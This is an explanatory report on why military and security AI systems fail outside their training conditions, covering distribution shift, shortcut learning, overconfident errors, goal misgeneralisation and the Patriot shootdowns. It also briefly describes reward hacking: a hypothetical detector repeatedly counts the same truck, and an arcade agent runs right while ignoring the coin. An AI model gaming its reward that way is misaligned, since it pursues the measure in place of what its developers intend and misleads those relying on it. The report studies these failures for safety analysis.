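# When AI systems fail in unanticipated circumstances: the risk for military and security use

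## What does it mean for an AI system to fail in circumstances nobody anticipated?

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in drone footage, steer vehicles, recommend targets and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Such a system can perform well in development and testing, then fail in a situation its developers did not foresee. These failures are often a nuisance in civilian life, but in military use they can cause unintended deaths or push two states towards a war that neither wanted.

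Puscas's 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *AI and International Security*, describes a hypothetical case in which a state sends a surveillance drone to track movement along a contested border. The drone has a camera-based guidance system as well as satellite navigation, because an opponent can jam or falsify the satellite signal. Its developers trained the guidance software on footage from the drone's own flights and from simulated ones. The camera-based system fails over a clutter of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may read this as a provocation or an attack and shoot. That would be inadvertent escalation, in which an act worsens a conflict without being meant to.

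The drone in this story can fail without anything breaking. Its camera can take sharp pictures and its software can run without a fault. The part that causes the failure is one the developers added for safety, to guard against a danger they did foresee.

A safety failure is an unintended failure of a system, as opposed to one caused by a deliberate attack. A system's operating conditions are the range of environments, inputs and tasks for which its developers designed and tested it. The drone was outside its operating conditions some time before it left its own airspace. Engineers call a system brittle if it works well within a set of assumptions but fails sharply outside them. Puscas gives the example of a model that has learned from thousands of pictures of ships but still misses a ship when the weather changes. A brittle system may be excellent within its operating conditions, which is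 part of the danger, because its users have every reason to trust it until it leaves those conditions.

Puscas divides the risks of AI into three groups. Safety risks come from limits in how people build AI systems and how the systems work. Cybersecurity risks come from malicious attacks. Human-machine interaction risks come from the way people use a system. The standard example is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which can lead an operator to cause an accident even when the software works as its engineers intended. Puscas acknowledges that the groups overlap in practice, since a model that performs badly when its input changes slightly is also easier to attack. Puscas made this division for a project on confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between states, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce the risk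 of misreading each other.

### Four explanations for one stray drone

If investigators recovered the drone, they might find that a component had failed, perhaps because a lens cracked or a coding error froze the drone's position estimate. They might find that every part worked as built but the design did not cover this kind of terrain. The developers might have specified the task wrongly, for instance by rewarding the software for a smooth course with no penalty for crossing a border. Or the neighbour might have lured the drone across with false signals.

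Computer engineers drew similar distinctions long before the current wave of AI. Neumann's 1994 classification, reproduced in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), has separate entries for omissions in the requirements, design flaws, hardware faults, program bugs, mistakes in use and wilful misuse.

The central case is a system that works as built in a situation its design does not cover. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, calls such cases functional insufficiencies. The sensors operate as designed, the software executes correctly and the model behaves as trained, but the outcome is still unacceptable. Camacho works for Parasoft, a software-assurance company, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but his description fits the drone. It also explains why the usual defences help so little here. A self-test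 finds no broken part, a backup computer with the same software makes the same mistake, and repair restores the system to an original state that already had the flaw.

A related cause of failure is a wrong specification, meaning that the rules, data or rewards that define what a system is supposed to do don't match what its developers want. Puscas imagines a system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects in an area, and that learns to circle a small patch and count the same truck again and again. The system does what the reward specifies, but not what the developers wanted. Mistakes of this kind often stay hidden until a new situation exposes the difference, so it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failure came from the specification or from the unanticipated circumstances.

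Much of the vocabulary comes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. It lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure.

| Unintended failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from the true one, and the system maximises the stated one | The truck counter described above |
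| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal | A robot that moves a box knocks over a vase in its path |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when the environment differs from the one in which it learned or passed its tests | Software agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation; researchers moved the lava slightly and the agents no longer avoided it |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody has manipulated | Researchers find such inputs by searching for the cases a model gets wrong |
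| Common corruption | Ordinary disturbances degrade the result | Fog, noise, or a change of brightness or contrast |
| Incomplete testing | Developers did not test the system in the realistic conditions of its use | The wind has knocked down a stop sign |

Reward hacking and side effects are specification errors. Distributional shift, natural adversarial examples and common corruption are ways a situation can fall outside what the system was designed for. Distributional shift, which the rest of the field usually calls "distribution shift", is a difference between the data a model was trored or tested on and the data it encounters in use. Incomplete testing differs from these five problems because it is a failing of the developers and explains why nobody noticed the others in time. Puscas leaves it out when reprinting the list.

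Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits the truck counter well but the fog example less well, because a model that mistakes a ship for a cloud is not correct in any useful sense.

Unanticipated failure is harder to separate from deliberate attack. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons lists causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the current version repeats this list, which includes both "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" and decoys and "other enemy countermeasures". A break-in cannot serve as the dividing line, because Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that in seven of their eleven attacks the attacker violates no traditional notion of access or authorisation. In those cases the attacker shows the system something,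 as any user or passer-by could.

A better way to distinguish safety failures from attacks is by what the opponent was trying to defeat. Armies hid tanks under nets long before neural networks were used to find them, so a competent developer expects nets. If a model fails on ordinary camouflage, there was a gap in its operating conditions, and this is a safety failure. It is an attack if someone computes a pattern to defeat that particular model. A crew that discovers by trial and error that one sort of tarpaulin makes the drones fly past falls between the two. No definition settles that case, and investigators may not know which of the three happened.

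### What counts as unanticipated

People call a circumstance "unanticipated" in at least three situations. Sometimes nobody imagined it. Sometimes somebody imagined it, but it never reached the training data or the tests because it was rare, or because it was expensive or dangerous to stage. And sometimes the developers knew about the system's limitation but the users did not.

The last two are probably more common than the word suggests. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, writes that many and perhaps most so-called unknown unknowns were knowable in advance. Investigations of space shuttle disasters and train derailments commonly find that someone on the project had the key knowledge but it never reached the people in charge. Browning writes about project management in general and gives no count for AI systems, but the same pattern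 could easily apply to a drone whose engineers knew it struggled over lakes.

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on data problems in military autonomous systems, writes that these systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is right about particular errors but too strong for types of error. A developer can foresee that fog or unfamiliar terrain will hurt a vision system, but nobody can foresee exactly where and when it will make a fatal misreading.

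The remedy depends on who, if anyone, foresaw the circumstances. More data and tests help with circumstances that somebody has imagined. A sentence in the manual or a warning on the screen helps with limits that the developers already know. For circumstances nobody has imagined, the only remedy is general caution, such as a wide margin between the drone's route and the border. Even circumstances that somebody has imagined cannot always be fully prepared for. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) reprints a comparison of two theories of safety by Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents. The more pessimistic theory holds that organisations cannot train for operations that are unimagined, highly dangerous or politically unpalatable, and operations of the last two kinds can be foreseen.

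### The systems concerned

Hand-written software follows rules set by a programmer, such as classifying an object as a missile if it approaches faster than a given speed. These rules also fail in situations the programmer overlooked, but an engineer can read them and see what they cover. In machine learning, developers instead choose a statistical model with many adjustable values and an objective function, which CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes as an expression that is large when the model performs poorly and small when it performs well. A training procedure then adjusts the values to reduce errors on the training examples. The finished model contains no written definition of a ship and no description of the conditions under which it can recognize one. As UNIDIR noted in 2016, even the people who run such a system do not fully understand the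 logic it has learned.

An ordinary image classifier, once trained, will usually return the same answer for exactly the same picture. Camacho is therefore a little imprecise in adding that deep-learning models do not give the same output for the same input, as classical software does. But a camera in the field never takes exactly the same picture twice, and small changes in light or angle can alter the answer in ways that no one can fully predict.

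Four kinds of system come up repeatedly in this report. An image recognition system assigns a label, such as "truck", "launcher" or "school", to a picture or part of one. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, while a person keeps the formal decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

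The definitions are imprecise, especially for autonomous weapons, a term with no settled meaning according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril describes the drone as able to carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person must still approve each strike. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on the orders in force when it is used. AI agents fit the existing categories even less well, because they may plan an operation without being part of any weapon. Meanwhile, military reliance on autonomous systems is growing. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon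 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### Why military and security use is a hard case

The events that matter most in security work, such as a surprise attack, almost never happen. Their base rate, or share of everything the system processes, is close to zero, so developers have few real examples to learn from. Data on more common things can be lopsided. A military may have plenty of satellite and overhead drone imagery but very little from any other angle, as the researcher and former naval aviator Missy Cummings observes in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A maker of driverless cars can fill such a gap by sending out more cars, but an air force cannot easily photograph an enemy's launchers from the roadside. In the older Air Force trial that the title refers to, a targeting algorithm was accurate perhaps 25 percent of the time, against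 a supposed 90. It was also badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right.

Simulation partly solves this problem, but DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a gap between simulated and real conditions that shows when, for example, a drone moves from a dense city to a coast. DSIAC also contrasts military systems with warehouse robots, which work in places their owners control, and notes that it is often impossible to model an adversary. Unlike terrain, an adversary also adapts to the system. An army that keeps losing vehicles will soon move, paint or hide them differently.

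Autonomous weapons are also hard to test repeatedly in real conditions. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to envisage an equivalent for weapons that make targeting and attack decisions. The Department of Defense sensibly requires that a weapon system show its performance "under realistic conditions", but nobody can fully meet that requirement for a war that has not yet happened. According to the pessimistic theory in Sagan's comparison, denial of responsibility and faulty reporting can severely limit what people learn from accidents when they do occur. Time pressure also adds to the problem. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) argue in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that short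 decision times raise the risk of failure in systems whose operational cases are already difficult to plan for.

Developers can anticipate a system's circumstances more easily for some military uses than for others. A gun that defends a ship at close range against incoming missiles has a narrow job in a constrained setting, so its developer can describe most of the situations it will meet. This gets harder as the surroundings become more varied and the system has more freedom to act in them.

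### From a wrong output to a harmful act

Technical risk is the risk that a system errs, and operational risk is the risk that the error affects a mission. An image classifier that labels a milk lorry as a missile launcher has failed technically, but the mission loses only a few seconds if an analyst spots the error and deletes the label. If the label passes into a list of targets, people may die. UNIDIR makes the same distinction by reserving "accident" for failures that cause unintended harm to people. It also notes that a failed system may keep functioning in a very altered way. For weapons, the Federation of American Scientists quotes the earlier US directive's term "unintended engagement", which means a use of force that damages people or objects that the operators did not intend to target.

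An error rate from the laboratory therefore measures only part of the risk. The common definition of risk that Puscas takes from the US standards institute NIST combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and the consequences depend on where and how people use the system. The drone's navigation error would waste some fuel and cause a detour if it happened a hundred kilometres inland.

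Human pilots who lose their way tend to do so one at a time, and some will realise their mistake when they see a river on the wrong side. IDA, a US defence research institute, warns that machines lack the common sense that averts many failures, and that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across an operating force. If a squadron of border drones with the same software misread a valley, they could all cross the border together, and the neighbouring country's radar operators would see several intrusions at once.

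## Why do trained systems break outside the conditions they were built for?

Developers usually test an image classifier by shuffling their collection of pictures, training the model on most of them and scoring it on the rest. A model that labels 99 percent of the held-back pictures correctly can cope with new pictures from the same collection, but its score is not direct evidence of how well it would label pictures from another border, season or war.

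Let P stand for the training conditions, meaning the kinds of picture the collection could contain and how often each occurs, and let Q likewise stand for the conditions of use. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. For a classifier h, the expected error under P, written $\varepsilon_P(h)$, is the probability that h mislabels a picture taken at random from P, and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ is the same probability for Q. The shuffled test estimates $\varepsilon_P(h)$, but whoever deploys the system needs to know $\varepsilon_Q(h)$.

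Suppose that 99 percent of the training pictures show desert and 1 percent show snow, and that h labels every desert picture correctly and every snow picture wrongly. Its error under P is 1 percent. If an army then uses h in a country where 90 percent of the pictures show snow, the error rises to 90 percent, even though h is the same, because snow is ninety times as common.

Suppose the correct labels stay the same, and no kind of picture is more than w times as common in use (Q) as in training (P). Then the error rate in use, $\varepsilon_Q(h)$, is at most w times the error rate under P, $\varepsilon_P(h)$. But if some kind of picture turns up in use and never occurred in training, no such w exists, and a low error rate under P does not guarantee a low one under Q.

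### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error in use that does not depend on this ratio. It covers classifiers that choose between two labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier h in a family H satisfies

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

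- $\varepsilon_P(h)$ is the error under training conditions.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is the divergence, a measure of how different two sets of unlabelled pictures are for classifiers of this family. Take any two classifiers from H and count how often they disagree with each other on pictures from P, then on pictures from Q. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce.
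- The square root is an allowance for working from samples of m′ pictures from each side. It shrinks as m′ grows, and it rises with d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is.
- $\lambda$ is the combined error, under P plus under Q, of the one classifier in H that does best on both together.

To prove the bound, let h\* be that best joint classifier. The error of h under Q is at most the error of h\* under Q plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree under Q. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate under P plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their errors under P. Combining these inequalities gives every term in the bound except the sampling term.

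An air force that wants to use a classifier in a new country could estimate the divergence in advance from unlabelled footage. One rough method is to train a second classifier to tell the old footage from the new. If it can't, the two are close. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels under Q, which nobody has until people label footage from the new country. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both places, and more training data from P will not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that $\lambda$ can be large even when the divergence is zero. Any promise about performance in a new country therefore depends on the assumption, stated or not, that $\lambda$ is small.

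The bound is nearly useless for estimating actual error rates. For a very simple family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 10, and 100,000 pictures from each side, the sampling term alone adds about 0.2 at 95 percent confidence. With a VC dimension of a million and a million pictures from each side, the term exceeds 21, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Neural networks can easily have a VC dimension that high. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence may be hard to estimate in practice because it requires a search for the worst case. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a classifier may do far better in a new place than the bound guarantees. The bound is mainly useful for separating the conditions that have to be met for a classifier to work there.

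### Inputs, meanings and base rates

The simplest way for P and Q to differ is in the images themselves, which researchers call covariate shift. Examples are the border drone that encounters unfamiliar lakes and a classifier that was trained on images of tanks in summer and has to find them under snow. The correct label for a tank is the same in both seasons, so a good enough classifier could in principle handle both.

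The problem is worse when the right label for the same picture changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, gives a civilian example from attempts to map poverty by satellite. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof tends to mark a wealthier household than a thatched one, but in other countries it may mark a poorer one. A military counterpart might be a column of pick-up trucks driving at night without lights that carries fighters in one war and families fleeing air strikes in another. Here $\lambda$ is large because a classifier that works from the picture alone has to give the same answer in both wars and will be wrong in one of them.

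P and Q can also differ in their base rates, where each kind of object looks the same but the proportions have changed. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of friendly ones. Its developers test it on equal numbers of each, but an army then uses it where there are 4,000 friendly objects for every hostile one.

| | 4,000 hostile, 4,000 friendly | 1 hostile, 4,000 friendly |
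|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 3,960 | 0.99 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | about 2.4% |
| Share of all objects mislabelled | 1% | 1% |

The expected error is 1 percent in both places, so the developers could promise 99 percent accuracy and be right in the field, yet about 40 of every 41 alarms there would still be false, as the last row shows. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one friendly object in 4,000, which is one-fortieth of its current rate. Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 faced a similar imbalance, with far more friendly aircraft than hostile missiles, when their batteries shot down allied planes.

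A change in base rates is easy to correct if the new proportions are known. Operators can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct, and they can raise the threshold for sounding one. But an army often doesn't know what proportion of objects are hostile, because it bought the detector to find that out.

### What the training data leaves undecided

A classifier trained on thousands of images of tanks can miss a tank in snow that a person would recognize. This happens partly because many different rules fit the same training data, and nothing in training favors the one the developers intended.

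In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change.

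Real shortcuts can be harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and in effect used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. They also mention the "tank legend", an old and probably apocryphal story about an army network that seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

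The choice of network affects which shortcuts a system can learn. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, could not have used the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. But the researchers could make that choice only because they knew which shortcut to block.

Models trained on the same data can fail in different ways when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained each model repeatedly with the same design and data, varying only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which fixes the network's starting values. The resulting models scored about equally well on held-back data. The researchers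 then ran stress tests, which check a model on particular subgroups, on data that differs from the training data in a known way, or on pairs of inputs that should get the same answer. On these tests the models' results differed, and the researchers report signs of this in every application they tried.

Some researchers attribute failures outside the training conditions to underspecification. An algebra problem with more unknowns than equations is underspecified. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one. Similarly, many models can score acceptably on held-back data, and a training procedure that checks only that score will return one of them more or less by accident.

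This complicates the certification of military systems. If a contractor retrains a model on the same data with the same method, perhaps to move it to new hardware, the new model may have the same test score but different weaknesses. IDA's warning that machines with the same training will fail together applies to copies of one trained model. A retrained model may fail under different conditions, which nobody has tested.

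The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Koh and colleagues found that, across eight of their ten datasets, scores varied between repeated trainings by an average of about 2.6 points under shifted conditions and 2.0 under familiar ones, a very small difference. They suggest this may be because WILDS provides training data from many sources and lets developers choose between models using a separate set of shifted data. If so, underspecification is a real problem, but good practice can reduce it.

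### A capable system with the wrong goal

Systems that act can also keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple arcade game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

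CoinRun's developers rewarded the right thing, unlike the truck counter's, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions gets stuck or does nothing sensible, and they think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous. A drone that flies expertly to the wrong place is a bigger problem than one that loses its bearings and comes down in a field.

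Sometimes the right goal is itself unclear. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, but nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

In these games, the problem took very few examples to fix. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But to choose these examples, the researchers had to know that the coin's position needed to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised correctly after it went on learning in the new levels without any information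 about reward, though a weapon would have to do that learning during a war. These small games show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it would occur in a military system.

### Satellite pictures from later years

The best-known measurements close to a military task come from WILDS. One of its datasets contains satellite pictures, which a model must sort into 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls, road bridges and educational institutions. Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network on about 77,000 pictures from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on pictures of other places from the same years and on pictures from 2016 to 2018.

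| Accuracy | Pictures from the training years | Pictures from 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pictures | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Worst of five world regions | 58.3% | 32.3% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |

The average fell by less than seven points, which a buyer might accept. But Africa went from one of the two best regions to by far the worst, while the other four stayed between 55 and 60 percent. The average alone would not have shown this collapse, nor would a test by region on the older pictures, because it appeared only when region and time changed together.

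Part of the drop might have occurred because the later pictures were harder, rather than because of the shift. To check, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of pictures, half of them from 2013 to 2018. It reached 48.6 percent accuracy in its worst region on the later pictures. By this fairer comparison, the shift lowered accuracy by about 16 points rather than 26, which is still a large drop.

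The drop in accuracy in Africa seems to have had several causes. One was the mix of buildings, since the African pictures showed many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities than pictures from elsewhere. A shortage of African training pictures cannot fully explain the drop, because Oceania had the fewest and its accuracy held up. Koh and colleagues guess that buildings in Oceania look more like those in the regions with more training pictures, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts, but none helped on this dataset, and all three scored slightly below ordinary training in the worst region.

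These results come from models that are now outdated, and the datasets were not a representative sample of real-world conditions. Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance dropped sharply and left out others in which it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. WILDS is good evidence that an ordinary change of place and date can severely degrade a classifier's performance, but it does not show whether such changes usually do.

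### Why the wrong answers come with high confidence

A failing classifier would do less harm if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, but often it doesn't, partly because of how confidence is calculated. A typical network gives each possible label a score, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that they add up to 100 percent. If a network has only two labels and gives "launcher" a score of 4 and "truck" a score of 1, its confidence in "launcher" is 95 percent.

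An irrigation pipe on a farm trailer is long and round and sits on wheels, so a picture of one may well score 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "truck" again. The system will then answer "launcher" at 95 percent, because the calculation uses only the difference between the scores and has no option for "neither". The 95 percent means that the picture has more of the features that separated launchers from trucks in training. That is a sensible measure of confidence if every picture shows a launcher or a truck.

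Training makes this worse because it penalises the network for low confidence on the training pictures but not for high confidence on anything else. The network learns a boundary between the labels, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. A very strange picture can lie far from it. If the pipe produced scores of 8 and 2, the same calculation would return 99.8 percent. In networks built from the usual components, the gap between scores tends to keep growing as an input moves further from the training data, so confidence can approach 100 percent on the least familiar inputs. The percentage does not show whether an input is unfamiliar, but developers can add a separate check for that.

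Calibration can also fail when every image is familiar but the proportion of hostile objects changes. If hostile and friendly objects were equally common, the detector in the table above could accurately assign 99 percent confidence to each of its alarms. With one hostile object per 4,000 friendly ones, it would still assign 99 percent, but only 2.4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The most frequently quoted military example is the Air Force trial mentioned earlier, which Defense One reported in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* says the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Retellings usually mention only the change of angle. The article calls the change "a subtle tweak", which seems to understate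 it. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, nobody can say which change caused the failure.

The numbers are also uncertain. Both the accuracy of about 25 percent and the confidence of 90 percent come from spoken remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The article doesn't report the number of pictures or the exact score under the original conditions. The 90 percent might be the program's average stated confidence or the share of answers it was confident about. A later Military Times account describes the result as occurring "in real conditions", but the original article describes only a test of an experimental program. It would be wrong to cite 25 percent as the accuracy of military AI in the field.

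Even so, the gap between confidence and accuracy is so large that it would remain even if the figures were quite imprecise. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy and blamed it on the wrong training data, but that is only part of the explanation. Training on pictures taken from above would probably have helped the system with such pictures. It would still have produced overconfident output for the next unfamiliar sensor, with no way to detect that the input was new.

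*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), generalizes this sort of result, claiming that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident and wrong outputs in another, and that performance outside the training conditions "degrades unpredictably and without warning". ARI asserts this without measuring it. The danger is real, but the rule is too strong. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on satellite images declined gradually over the years, and an air force could track such a decline if it kept checking the system's outputs against what was actually on the ground. Researchers are also still working on the problem of confident errors. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tests a method for keeping stated confidence accurate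 when conditions change, partly on the WILDS satellite images.

### Do larger models and broader data remove the problem?

A hopeful explanation is that these models failed because they had seen too little. If a model has learned from nearly every country, season and type of camera, few circumstances will be much more common in use than in training, and the ratio w stays small. There is decent evidence for this. Adding a few randomly placed coins during training largely fixed the arcade agent. Including later pictures in the satellite training set, while keeping its size the same, improved performance in the worst region by 16 points and reduced performance on older pictures by about one point.

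Work with newer models suggests the same thing. CLIP is a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tuned four CLIP models, which means training them further on a smaller set of data for one job, in this case identifying land use in satellite pictures. It presents a method for doing this without losing robustness to unfamiliar data, and reports that the method consistently improved results on new places and later dates. But it tested the models on 17 countries they had not seen in fine-tuning, whereas Koh and colleagues divided the pictures by year and kept every region in the training set. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore would not measure progress. Results for CLIP also don't show how the much larger vision-language models of 2026 would do.

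Geirhos and colleagues, however, argued in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large collections contain systematic biases too. Cows mostly stand on grass in a million photographs just as they do in a thousand. Their argument predates the current models and is probably too pessimistic about ordinary objects, since a large enough collection will include a fair number of cows on beaches. It is more convincing for military objects such as an enemy's missile launchers, because pictures of them are scarce. A developer who starts from a broad model still has to train it to recognise the launchers from a narrow set of pictures, which may bring the shortcuts back.

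So breadth should help most with changes in the input, such as weather, terrain, lighting and the angle of view, especially when the training data covers them well. It does almost nothing for base rates, because past pictures cannot show what share of objects will be hostile in next month's fighting. A larger model might cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but with one hostile object per 4,000 friendly ones, about four in five alarms would still be false.

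A vision-language model has an advantage when meanings change, because it can take in text along with the picture. If a user tells it that families are fleeing along a certain road at night, then the same picture of pick-up trucks comes with different text in the two wars, and a single model can answer correctly in both. The extra information makes $\lambda$ in the bound smaller. But somebody has to know about the families and tell the system, and it is most likely to go wrong when nobody has told it.

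Training data also goes out of date. In the WILDS satellite pictures, average accuracy was 48.1 percent for 2017, the last year in the set, lower than for the later period as a whole. Adding some pictures from the later years to the training data raised it to 54.3 percent. An air force could do the same by retraining often, if it can get correctly labelled pictures of new equipment and camouflage while the other side is still changing both.

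## What happened when earlier automated weapons and warning systems met the unforeseen?

The automated weapons and warning systems of the Cold War and the 2003 Iraq war ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. The American Patriot air-defence system, for instance, classified an object as a missile if its flight path and other features fell within set limits. Nobody trained these systems on examples, so they could not learn shortcuts from data as an image classifier can. Their failures are therefore not direct evidence of how often a trained model will fail.

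The earlier systems resemble trained models in everything but the software itself. Engineers made assumptions about where the system would work, an army used it somewhere else, and a crew had very little time to decide whether to believe it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in American military accidents, argues that such cases are a good foundation for understanding the risks of military AI, which will also reach soldiers as software. The argument is convincing for crews, deployment and procurement, but less so for repair, because a trained network has no written rule for an engineer to find and tighten.

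Image networks may also make different mistakes from hand-written rules. A hand-written rule tends to fail in ways a person can follow. For example, a jet coming in to land does look a bit like a missile descending on a target. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study in which image networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in pictures that look like static to a person.

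### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the automatic mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which covers a lower and far more cluttered part of the sky.

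When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step themselves. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and, by Hawley's account, then cut its crews' training and experience level. In 1992, Hawley set out the known dangers of automation in a paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

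A 1991 accident showed how a wrong assumption about how a system will be used can make it fail. A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Ding explains that a timing error in the software grew as the computer kept running, until the battery could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

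The 2003 invasion of Iraq differed in another way from the conditions Patriot was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. It puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile, the same as in the false-alarm arithmetic above. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which the Board says would be necessary under heavy missile attack. This worked well against the missiles. The crews engaged all nine, and the Board counts eight successes and one probable success.

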